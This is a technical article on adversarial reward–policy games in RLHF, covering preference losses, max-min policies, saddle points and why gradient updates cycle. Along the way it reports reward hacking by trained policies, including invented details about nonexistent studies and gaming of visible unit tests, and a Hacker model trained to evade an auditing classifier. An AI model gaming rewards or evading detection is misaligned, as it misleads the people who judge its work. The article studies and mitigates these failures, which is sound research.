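# Adversarial reward–policy games in RLHF: alternating and gradient descent–ascent updates, and how close they come to the max-min policy

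## The game between a policy and a reward model fitted to preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of adjusting a language model to people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In an adversarial reward–policy game, the scoring model also changes during this last step instead of staying fixed. It lowers the scores of the language model's current answers as far as the human comparisons allow, and the language model is trained to produce answers that still score well. The aim is to keep the language model from exploiting errors in the scores.

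The *policy*, $\pi$, is the language model being trained. It assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid q)$ to each response $a$ to a prompt $q$. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a fixed model that the policy is compared with, usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts. The *reward model* is a function $r(q,a)$ that gives each response a numerical reward, and the value $V_r(\pi)$ is the average reward that $r$ gives to the policy's responses.

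### From comparisons to a reward

Most of the work on these games ties rewards to comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $a'$ at

$$P(a \succ a') = \frac{e^{r(q,a)}}{e^{r(q,a)} + e^{r(q,a')}} = \sigma\big(r(q,a) - r(q,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The model cannot represent cycles where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although human preference data do contain them (*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

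The *preference loss* $L(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the human comparisons under this model. With $a_i^+$ for the response that people preferred in comparison $i$ and $a_i^-$ for the other one,

$$L(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r(q_i,a_i^+) - r(q_i,a_i^-)\right)}\Big).$$

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the reward model had the preferred response one point ahead, and 1.31 if it had it one point behind. Ordinary reward modelling looks for the $\hat r$ with the smallest loss. (Some papers divide the sum by $N$, which only rescales the constants that appear below.)

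### Overoptimisation and the KL penalty

A reward model $\hat r$ fitted to a finite set of comparisons is wrong in places, and a policy that maximises $V_{\hat r}$ drifts towards those where $\hat r$ is too high. The learned reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called *reward overoptimisation* or reward hacking.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters against Bradley–Terry reward models and used the average of two larger reward models as the measure of true quality. After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in that measure. Measured quality levelled off but did not collapse. Policies trained against one of the reward models made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, because that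 reward model scored confident specifics highly. The 41% to 66% estimate is only as good as the two larger reward models are as a stand-in for human opinion. They agreed with two AI judges from another model family on about 85% of test pairs.

Their training already included the usual safeguard, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(a \mid q)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q))$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference rarely gives. With a penalty weight $\tau$, the policy maximises $V_{\hat r}(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the exact solution is

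$$\pi_\tau(a \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{\hat r(q,a)/\tau}.$$

The penalty made a large difference in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which used an ordinary reward model and PPO, a common policy-optimisation algorithm, to train a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. An AI judge preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 25.6% of the time before this training, 40.2% after training with the penalty, and 7.2% after training without it.

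The KL penalty, however, measures distance from the reference, which is at best a rough proxy for lack of evidence. In the formula, an error in $\hat r$ enters through the exponential of the error divided by $\tau$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this to derive how much true reward a policy loses by training on a flawed reward model, and find that the loss grows steeply as the penalty loosens. But a tight penalty holds back every departure from the reference, including those that the comparisons strongly support.

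Collecting more comparisons also helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of a response as picking from a large pool using $N$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$. In their model, the gain in true reward grows no faster than $\sqrt{\min\{\log N, K\}}$. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, follow the $\sqrt{\log N}$ curve closely.

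### Coverage, and the worst reward that still fits

Comparisons help evaluate a policy only if they carry information about the responses it produces. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data consist of one comparison, in which a beats b, so a reward model can give c any score without changing the preference loss. In this example, a method that fits the policy directly to the comparison can raise the probability of c from 0.1 under the reference policy to 0.5.

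*Coverage* makes this precise. Let $\Delta_r(a,a') = r(q,a) - r(q,a')$, and let $r^\star$ be the true reward. The coverage coefficient of a policy is

$$C(\pi) = \sup_{r}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta_{r^\star}(a,a') - \Delta_r(a,a')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\Delta_{r^\star}(a,a') - \Delta_r(a,a'))^2\big]}},$$

or zero if that is negative. The denominator is the typical error of $r$ on the kind of pairs that people compared. The numerator is the amount by which $r$ undervalues the policy relative to the reference. If $C(\pi) = 5$, a reward model that is off by 0.1 on the data can be off by as much as 0.5 on this policy. In the three-response example a policy that often answers c has infinite $C$, since a reward model can agree perfectly with the truth on a and b and have c completely wrong.

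Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who introduced this coefficient, also gave the adversarial problem its basic form. Their method keeps every reward model that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, up to a tolerance $\zeta$, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r\,:\,L(r)\,\le\, L(\hat r)+\zeta}\; \big[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

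A policy that relies on responses the data hardly cover does badly under this objective, because some reward model in the set gives those responses low scores. The loss is small for a policy that is well supported by the data. The bracketed term is the *relative value* of the policy, and the solution is the *max-min policy*.

For a closely related objective with a KL term, Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the max-min policy against any competitor $\pi$ shrinks like $(C(\pi)^2 + 1)/\sqrt{N}$, plus a smaller term for the competitor's distance from the reference. So the data need to cover only one good policy. The result assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. Its constant also contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards, and this factor is about 445 for $R = 3$. The theorem is more useful for showing what the shortfall depends on than for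 calculating its size.

### The penalised game

The difficulty with Zhan and colleagues' problem is the constraint. They note themselves that the max-min step is computationally hard in general, and Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the constrained problem intractable for flexible model classes such as neural networks. The usual way out is to turn the constraint into a penalty. This gives the game objective

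$$f(\pi, r) = V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\, L(r),$$

which the policy maximises and the reward model minimises. Xu and colleagues use exactly this form. Liu and colleagues put the weight on the relative value instead, so that their $\eta$ plays the part of $1/\beta$, and they keep a KL penalty inside the game. The consistency weight $\beta$ controls how far the reward model may stray from the data in order to hurt the policy, and its choice is delicate. With one fixed $\beta$ the penalised game is a relative of the constrained problem and no longer a restatement of it, since the multiplier that enforces the constraint exactly would differ from policy to policy.

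The objective $f$ uses the relative value $V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ rather than the simpler $V_r(\pi)$ because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor $L(r)$. If $f$ contained $V_r(\pi)$ alone, the reward model could keep lowering $f$ by subtracting ever larger constants from all its scores, without changing $L(r)$. With unbounded rewards, every policy would then have a worst case of minus infinity, and the game could not rank policies. The constant cancels in the relative value.

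The subtraction has a second benefit. The reference policy has relative value zero under every reward model, so its worst case in the constrained problem is zero, and the max-min policy does at least that well. Provided the true reward lies within the tolerance, the max-min policy is therefore no worse than the reference by people's actual preferences. The penalised game gives a slightly weaker promise. The worst case of the reference is now $\beta L(\hat r)$, and since the max-min policy $\pi_{\text{mm}}$ does no worse against any reward model, including the true one,

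$$V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{mm}}) - V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; -\beta\,\big[L(r^\star) - L(\hat r)\big].$$

The policy can fall below the reference by at most $\beta$ times the margin by which $\hat r$ fits the sample better than the true reward does. This bound holds for the exact max-min policy, which training seldom reaches.

### Best responses and saddle points

A player's *best response* is its optimal move when the other player's move is fixed. Since $L(r)$ does not depend on the policy, the policy's best response to a reward model is the policy with the highest value under that model, which is what ordinary RLHF without a KL penalty looks for. The reward model's best response to a policy $\pi$ is the $r$ that minimises $f(\pi, r)$.

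A *saddle point* is a pair $(\bar\pi, \bar r)$ in which each is a best response to the other:

$$f(\pi, \bar r) \;\le\; f(\bar\pi, \bar r) \;\le\; f(\bar\pi, r) \qquad \text{for all } \pi \text{ and } r.$$

If a policy and a reward model are near a saddle point but not at one, their duality gap is positive. The gap is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to its best response to the other.

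The order of moves matters in general. In the *max-min* problem, $\max_\pi \min_r f$, the policy commits first and the reward model answers. In the *min-max* problem, $\min_r \max_\pi f$, the reward model commits first. The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value. To see it, take any policy $\pi'$ and any reward model $r'$:

$$\min_r f(\pi', r) \;\le\; f(\pi', r') \;\le\; \max_\pi f(\pi, r').$$

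The left side does not depend on $r'$ and the right side does not depend on $\pi'$, so the inequality still holds when we choose $\pi'$ to maximize the left side and $r'$ to minimize the right side. Each player therefore does at least as well moving second as moving first.

Liu and colleagues show that the two values coincide when the set of reward models is compact and convex, or close enough to convex for their proof, and the policy may be any distribution over the responses the reference policy can give. Linear reward models with bounded weights meet the condition. Nobody has proved such a guarantee for the set of functions a particular neural network can represent.

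### Two answers and no data

A small example makes the definitions concrete. There is one prompt with two possible answers, A and B. The reference gives each half the time. The policy gives A with probability $1/2 + x$, where $x$ runs from $-1/2$ (always B) to $1/2$ (always A). For the reward model only the difference $d = r(A) - r(B)$ counts, and it lies between $-3$ and $3$, so that the strongest preference it can express is a 95% chance of winning. The relative value is

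$$\left(\tfrac12 + x\right) r(A) + \left(\tfrac12 - x\right) r(B) - \tfrac12\, r(A) - \tfrac12\, r(B) = x\,d,$$

and the game objective is $f(x,d) = x\,d + \beta L(d)$.

Suppose nobody has compared A and B. Then $L(d) = 0$ for every $d$, and $f(x,d) = x\,d$. The reward model's best response is $d = -3$ to a policy that favours A and $d = 3$ to one that favours B, so the policy's worst case is $-3|x|$. For example, a policy that gives A 60% of the time has a worst case of $-0.3$. The worst case is highest at $x = 0$, where it is zero. If the reward model moves first instead, the policy's best response to any $d \neq 0$ is to always give the favoured answer, which earns $|d|/2$. The reward model minimizes this at $d = 0$, where it is zero. The max-min and min-max values are therefore both zero, and the only saddle point is $x = 0$, $d = 0$, so the max-min policy stays at the reference when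 there are no comparisons.

On the same problem, ordinary RLHF can move away from the reference without any evidence. Every $d$ fits an empty dataset equally well, so the fitted value depends only on initialisation. If it happens to be $d = 1$, a policy with KL weight $\tau = 1$ gives A 73% of the time. If people in fact prefer B by one point, that policy loses 0.23 in relative value. But if people strongly prefer A, with $d = 3$, staying at the reference forgoes a gain of 1.5.

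The example also shows why the convexity conditions matter. If the policy must either always give A or always give B, the max-min value drops to $-1.5$ while the min-max value remains zero, so there is no saddle point.

Even with the full range of policies, knowing the reward at the saddle point is not enough to determine the policy there. At $d = 0$ every $x$ earns the same, so "always A" is as good a best response as the reference. This is why Liu and colleagues need their KL term. It makes the policy's best response unique, so the best response to the saddle-point reward is the max-min policy. Without such a term, $f$ is flat in $x$ when $d = 0$ and flat in $d$ when $x = 0$. Neither player's payoff changes if it alone moves slightly away from the saddle point, and players who improve step by step tend to circle the point without settling on it.

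## Reward models that are adversarial yet consistent with the preferences

In the two-answer example, nobody had compared A and B, so nothing constrained the reward model. Once there are comparisons, a reward model that lowers the policy's score too far starts to contradict people's choices, and the preference loss rises. How far it can lower the score depends on the form of the consistency term and its weight β.

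### The reward player's loss

Let $r_\theta$ be the reward model with adjustable parameters $\theta$. While the policy stays fixed, the reward model minimises

$$\ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(q,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r_\theta(q,a)\big] + \beta\, L(r_\theta),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term pushes down the scores of the responses that the policy currently gives, and the second pushes up the scores of the reference policy's responses. The third keeps the preferred response in each comparison ahead of the other one. From here on $L$ is the average over the $N$ comparisons instead of the sum, which changes the scale of β.

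With $\Delta_i = r_\theta(q_i,a_i^+) - r_\theta(q_i,a_i^-)$, the gradient is

$$\nabla\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla r_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla r_\theta] - \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\big[\nabla r_\theta(q_i,a_i^+) - \nabla r_\theta(q_i,a_i^-)\big].$$

The gradient is easy to estimate from a batch of responses from the policy, a batch from the reference and a batch of comparisons. One then moves $\theta$ a small step against the estimate.

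The first two terms pull with the same strength however low the policy's scores already are. A comparison pulls with strength $1-\sigma(\Delta_i)$, which is 0.05 when the preferred response is three points ahead, 0.5 when the two are level and 0.95 when it is three points behind. So the comparisons counteract the first two terms mainly once the reward model starts to score the preferred response below the other one. If the comparisons carry no information about a response, its score can fall to the lowest value the reward model allows. If the policy equals the reference, the first two terms cancel, leaving only the ordinary fit to the comparisons.

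In practice, the second term depends on which responses serve as the reference. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, take them from the preference dataset. Their theory assumes that the reference policy wrote both responses in every comparison. But in their experiments, much stronger language models wrote them, so the second term favoured those models' answers over the reference policy's.

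### A preference of 80%

Suppose people have now compared A and B, and A won 80% of the comparisons. The average preference loss is

$$L(d) = -0.8\,\log\sigma(d) - 0.2\,\log\sigma(-d), \qquad L'(d) = \sigma(d) - 0.8.$$

Ordinary reward modelling sets $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, which gives $d = \ln 4 = 1.386$. In the game the reward model minimises $x\,d + \beta L(d)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives its best response:

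$$\sigma(d) = 0.8 - \frac{x}{\beta}.$$

This is the reward one would fit if A's share of wins in the comparisons were lower by $x/\beta$. The more the policy favours A, the more the reward model discounts the evidence for A.

At $\beta = 1$ the saddle point is $d = 0$ with $x = 0.3$, so the policy gives A 80% of the time. The reward model then predicts a win rate of 0.5 when the actual rate is 0.8, and the policy gains nothing by changing. The worst-case value of $f$ is 0.50 for the reference policy, 0.69 for this policy and 0.61 for "always A", so moving partway towards A improves the worst case more than switching to it completely. The policy's 80% matches people's 80% preference for A only because $\beta = 1$.

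At $\beta = 5$, bringing $d$ down to zero would require $x = 1.5$, but $x$ cannot exceed 0.5, so the policy always gives A. The reward model's best response is $\sigma(d) = 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$, or $d = 0.847$, which still favours A. The two regimes switch at $\beta = 5/3$.

| β | Share of A in the max-min policy | $d$ at the saddle point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 0 |
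| 5/3 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.847 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.325 |
| no adversary (fitted reward) | 100% | 1.386 |

As β approaches zero, the comparisons lose their influence and the policy copies the reference policy, as it did without data. As β grows, the reward approaches the ordinary fitted reward, and the policy loses its protection against that reward's errors.

Ji and colleagues, who write β as λ, describe the same two limits for their algorithm, SPAC. At $\lambda = 0$ it becomes SPIN, a method that trains a model to imitate given answers. With very large λ and a single round it becomes direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model all three ways and averaged its scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The starting model scored 60.1. SPAC reached 64.5 after three rounds and DPO reached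 62.0, while SPIN reached 62.7 after one round and fell to 60.6 after three. An intermediate λ scored higher than either extreme, but the comparison rests on one random seed and the benchmarks do not measure human preference.

### Constraint, likelihood penalty or absolute difference

Zhan and colleagues impose a hard constraint on the summed preference loss, with tolerance ζ, that works for any class of reward models. Earlier work on linear rewards used a ball around the fitted weights. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same two-level problem.

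In the example, the constraint makes the max-min policy switch from the reference to always giving A once there are enough comparisons, with no intermediate policy. A reward model with $d = 0$ has a loss 0.193 higher per comparison than the fitted one. With a tolerance of $\zeta = 3$ and 15 comparisons, the total excess loss is 2.9, so the admissible set contains rewards that favour A and rewards that favour B, and the policy stays at the reference. With 20 comparisons the excess is 3.9, so every admissible reward favours A and the policy always gives A.

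The likelihood penalty is the $\beta L(r)$ used so far. Unlike the constraint, it allows intermediate policies.

Kang and Oh use a third form in their algorithm, APPO. Their comparisons are between *trajectories*, sequences of states and actions such as short clips of a robot arm at work. For a language model answering a single prompt, the whole response can be treated as one trajectory. They first fit $\hat r$ to the human comparisons and then penalise departures from it:

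$$\mathcal{E}(r;\hat r) = \mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\,\big|\Delta_r(a,a') - \Delta_{\hat r}(a,a')\big|\,\Big].$$

The human labels enter only through $\hat r$. The pairs $a, a'$ need no labels, so there can be many more of them than labeled comparisons.

### Why the likelihood needs a weight that grows with the data

Kang and Oh considered the plain likelihood difference, $L(r) - L(\hat r)$, and rejected it. Under suitable convexity conditions, the constrained problem for a given policy equals

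$$\max_{\beta\ge 0}\;\min_r\;\Big[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\big(L(r) - L(\hat r) - \zeta\big)\Big].$$

β is a Lagrange multiplier that rises until the reward model satisfies the constraint. The plain version fixes β at 1, and Kang and Oh point out that the resulting game has no guarantee of statistical efficiency.

In the example, with $\beta = 1$ and an average loss, the policy gives A 80% of the time whether there are 10 comparisons or a million. If people do prefer A in 80% of cases, always giving A has a relative value of 0.69, while this policy has a relative value of 0.42. The shortfall of 0.28 does not shrink with more data.

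A fixed weight β on the preference loss, however large, does not stop the reward model from departing from the data. Against "always A", the reward model gains 0.5 for each point by which it lowers $d$, while near the fitted value $\hat d$ the preference loss rises by only about $0.08\,(d-\hat d)^2$. For a small enough step, the linear gain exceeds the weighted quadratic penalty, so the reward model moves away from the fitted value, by roughly $3.1/\beta$ when β is large. The departure vanishes only if β keeps growing.

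SPAC can use the likelihood because its weight λ grows with the number of comparisons $n$. In Ji and colleagues' proof, the reward model's freedom to depart from the data contributes an error proportional to $\mathfrak{C}^2/\lambda$, where $\mathfrak{C}$ is a coverage coefficient for the optimal policy. Noise in the comparisons contributes another error proportional to $\lambda/n$. The sum is smallest when λ is proportional to $\mathfrak{C}\sqrt{n}$, and it then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $\beta = \sqrt{N}/2$ in the example, five comparisons with four wins for A give a policy that chooses A 84% of the time. A hundred comparisons with 80 wins give $\beta = 5$ and a policy that always chooses A.

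The absolute-difference loss does not require such growth. Half of all pairs sampled from the reference contain two different answers, so the loss is $\tfrac12|d - \hat d|$. Against "always A", each point by which the reward model moves $d$ away from $\hat d$ gains it 0.5 and adds a penalty of $\beta/2$, so the fitted reward is its best choice for any β above 1. Kang and Oh's theorem requires a constant weight larger than $C_{\text{TR}}$, the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability of a trajectory and the reference's.

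In the example, the APPO-style policy gives A 80% of the time at $\beta = 0.6$ and always gives A when $\beta > 1$, however many comparisons $\hat r$ is based on. A drawback is that the penalty guards against policies that move far from the reference's responses, but not against noisy labels on responses that the reference gives often. If people actually preferred B by 60 to 40, five comparisons would still show exactly four wins for A about 8% of the time. Always giving A would then lose 0.20 in relative value, and the likelihood game at $\beta = 1$ would lose 0.12. Kang and Oh's bound covers this error with a separate term that falls as the number of labelled comparisons rises.

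Neither recipe gives a number that one can look up, because both $\mathfrak{C}$ and $C_{\text{TR}}$ depend on the unknown optimal policy. For long texts $C_{\text{TR}}$ can also be enormous. If the optimal policy makes each of 200 tokens only 10% more likely than the reference does, the ratio for the whole response is about 190 million. (Kang and Oh note that their analysis also works with a definition based on reward errors, which can be much smaller.)

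In their robot-arm experiments, Kang and Oh weighted the adversarial part of the loss by 0.03, which is equivalent to weighting the consistency part by about 33. APPO learned successfully over a wide range of weights, although tuning improved the results.

Ji and colleagues had a different problem. They used about 20,000 prompts per round, for which $\sqrt n$ alone is about 140, and weights that large can make optimisation numerically unstable. So they passed the adversarial part of the loss through a log-sigmoid and set λ to 1.0. In effect, this treats each policy response as the loser of an invented comparison with the dataset's responses, and the gradient shrinks once the reward model scores the policy response well below them. The change makes training practical but alters the objective, so the theorem does not cover the models they trained.

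### Low on average or low for every response

A *pointwise* pessimistic reward is at or below the true reward for every response, while an *on-average* pessimistic reward only has to underestimate the current policy's average reward.

The game gives the second kind. The reward model could always choose the true reward $r^\star$, so its best response $r_\pi$ to a policy $\pi$ leaves $f$ no higher than $r^\star$ would. Rearranging gives

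$$V_{r_\pi}(\pi) - V_{r_\pi}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; V_{r^\star}(\pi) - V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\big[L(r^\star) - L(r_\pi)\big].$$

The policy's relative value under $r_\pi$ exceeds its true relative value by at most the last term, which is small when the true reward explains the comparisons nearly as well as the fitted one.

The inequality holds only for this $\pi$. At the saddle point for $\beta = 1$, the learned reward difference between A and B is zero, while the true difference is 1.386 if the 80% is accurate. The reward model undervalues the policy that gives A 80% of the time (0 instead of 0.42) but overvalues "always B" (0 instead of −0.69). If the policy moved towards B, the reward model would have to change too.

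One could compute a pointwise bound once, freeze it and optimise any policy against it. But for large neural networks, as Ji and colleagues note, it has the same problem as the hard constraint. On-average pessimism needs only one more round of reward training against the current policy, but the reward keeps changing. Xu and colleagues try to avoid this by making the reward pessimistic against one particular procedure, choosing the best of several sampled responses, and then freezing it.

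### Retraining, hardening and auditing

Several other methods also use competing models to counter reward hacking, or update the reward as the policy changes, but they work differently.

The oldest approach is to collect fresh human labels. A reward model trained on the initial policy's outputs has seen mostly mediocre answers, and according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) it can become miscalibrated at the high rewards that later policies reach. In iterated RLHF, people therefore compare the updated policy's outputs, developers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, and policy training continues. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this loop with a much larger reward model in place of the human labellers. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) also treats the loop as a game, but with the policy as the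 adversary. The policy finds responses that the reward model misjudges, people label them, and the reward model improves its fit to all the data so far. The adversarial reward model in SPAC and APPO receives no new information and is deliberately made wrong in the direction that hurts the policy. In the example, iterated RLHF would ask more people about A and B, while the adversarial game allows for errors using only the comparisons it has. Fresh labels can correct those errors, but they are slow to collect and expensive.

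Adversarial training can also make a reward model more robust before policy training begins. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attack reward models by editing a response that people rejected until it outscores the one they chose. The edits include character swaps, token replacements guided by the reward model's gradients, and replacements proposed by another language model. For each training response, they generate an altered copy and penalise the reward model if the copy scores higher than the original. They also train on small perturbations of the reward model's internal representation of the text.

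For a three-billion-parameter reward model, the combined training cut the success rate of simple character and word edits from 93% to 63%, with up to 512 editing steps allowed. Replacements proposed by a language model still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. RLHF results improved modestly. An AI judge preferred the policy trained on the hardened reward model in 46% of cases and the one trained on the ordinary reward model in 43%, with the rest ties, and the gap was wider under a stronger KL penalty. The hardened model stays fixed during policy training. Its training adds the assumption, absent from the comparisons, that damaging a text never improves it. This assumption does not help in the two-answer example, where neither A nor B is a damaged copy of the other.

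Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, set up a game between a Hacker and an Auditor while keeping the reward model frozen. The Hacker is a language model trained to maximize the reward model's score plus a bonus for escaping detection, with a KL penalty. The Auditor is a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. Its positive examples are preferred responses, checked against task-specific measures of quality. Its negative examples are Hacker responses that score above the preferred response and whose direction in the reward model's representation is unlike the one that separates preferred from rejected responses.

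After this first stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and run ordinary RLHF with the reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's probability, which reduces the reward for suspicious responses.

On 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with similarly high rewards, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploitative ones, while the Auditor's averaged 0.89 and 0.21. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the method reduced gaming of visible unit tests from 57% of responses under ordinary RLHF to 18%, and the model solved slightly more held-out problems. The rate before RLHF was 4%, so the method eliminated much, but not all, of the gaming that training introduced. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs, without an Auditor, left the rate at 32%.

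The Auditor can detect responses that exploit a flaw it has learned to recognise. It cannot determine whether the human comparisons support a reward, and Beigi and colleagues say their method may miss failures caused by deficient preference data. In the likelihood game, those comparisons limit the reward model. Where they are few or evenly split, the reward model can push the policy back towards the reference.

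## Why alternating and gradient updates cycle

In the two-answer example, the saddle points can be found by solving for both players by hand. That isn't feasible for a language model, so training updates the policy and the reward model step by step. Some update rules reach the saddle point, some circle it forever, and the most obvious one moves away from it unless the comparisons or a penalty prevents this.

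### What one step involves

Write $\phi$ for the policy's weights and $\theta$ for the reward model's. In a policy step, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the current reward model scores them. The weights $\phi$ then move a small distance along

$$\nabla_\phi f = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\phi}\big[r_\theta(q,a)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a\mid q)\big],$$

which makes high-scoring responses more likely, while $\theta$ stays fixed. In a reward step the policy stays fixed, and $\theta$ moves against the gradient $\nabla\ell$ from the previous section.

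*Simultaneous gradient descent–ascent* (GDA) computes both gradients at the same pair of models:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t + \eta_\pi \nabla_\phi f(\phi_t,\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_r \nabla_\theta f(\phi_t,\theta_t).$$

*Alternating GDA* uses $\phi_{t+1}$ in the second formula, so the updated policy writes new responses before the reward model is updated. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) points out that this is common practice in neural-network training because it needs no extra memory for the old weights. *Two-timescale GDA* gives the players different step sizes, or gives one player several steps for each step of the other. *Alternating best responses* train the reward model to convergence against a frozen policy, run a complete round of reinforcement learning against the frozen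 reward model, and repeat.

*Mirror ascent* changes only the policy's step:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a\mid q)\, e^{\eta\, r_t(q,a)}.$$

This is the policy that maximises $V_{r_t}(\pi) - \tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$, so the penalty measures distance from the previous policy, not the reference. The formula is easy to apply to a short list of answers but can't be applied exactly to all possible texts. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that when every response has its own parameter, the formula coincides with the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient by how strongly each weight affects the policy's output. For an actual language model, they substitute PPO's clipped updates.

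### Two answers without comparisons

With no data, the game is $f(x,d) = x\,d$, where the policy chooses response A with probability $1/2 + x$ and $d$ is A's reward minus the other response's reward. The saddle point is $x = 0$, $d = 0$.

If alternating best responses start at $x = 0.1$, the reward model first moves to $d = -3$. The policy then switches to always giving B, the reward model moves to $d = 3$, the policy switches to always giving A, and the cycle repeats forever. Each round of training looks successful in its logs because the policy raises its relative value from $-1.5$ to $1.5$, but the next reward model brings it back down. The duality gap is 3 throughout, the largest value this game allows.

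Small steps avoid the jumps, but simultaneous GDA does not converge either. With step size $\eta$ for both players, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta d_t$ and $d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta x_t$. When we square and add, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + d_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + d_t^2).$$

The distance to the saddle point therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step. At $\eta = 0.1$, that is 0.5% per step and about 64% over 100 steps. Infinitely small steps would follow a circle around the saddle point, but an actual step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. At $\eta = 0.1$, a full turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%. Smaller steps reduce the growth per turn, to 3% at $\eta = 0.01$, but the distance still grows at any step size.

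A run that starts at $x=0.1$, $d=0$ reaches the edge of the policy's range after about 340 steps. After that, with $x$ clipped to its range, the policy keeps swinging between always A and always B, while $d$ moves between about $-0.54$ and $0.54$. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proved the divergence for unbounded players. The paper studies generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data.

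### Alternating steps stay on an orbit

If the reward model updates using the policy's new position, $d_{t+1} = d_t - \eta x_{t+1}$, the outward drift disappears. The quantity $x^2 + d^2 + \eta\,x\,d$ then stays constant, as substitution confirms. A run that starts at $x = 0.1$, $d = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$ stays between 0.098 and 0.103 from the saddle point and never converges. With $\eta = 1$, the players return to their starting point every six steps.

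Bailey and colleagues prove this for all games of the form $x^\top\! A\, y$ with unbounded strategies, provided that $\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2} \le 2/\|A\|$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ stretches a vector (1 in the example). The motion is like that of a frictionless pendulum. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) develops this analogy for continuous-time learning, where the conserved energy corresponds to the players' total distance from the equilibrium.

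Noise in the updates pushes the players off their orbit. Suppose the reward model estimates $x$ from 64 sampled answers, with a typical error of 0.06. The errors push the players inwards as often as outwards, but each one adds to the expected squared distance from the saddle point. If alternating GDA starts exactly at the saddle point with $\eta = 0.1$, it is typically about 0.2 away after 1,000 steps.

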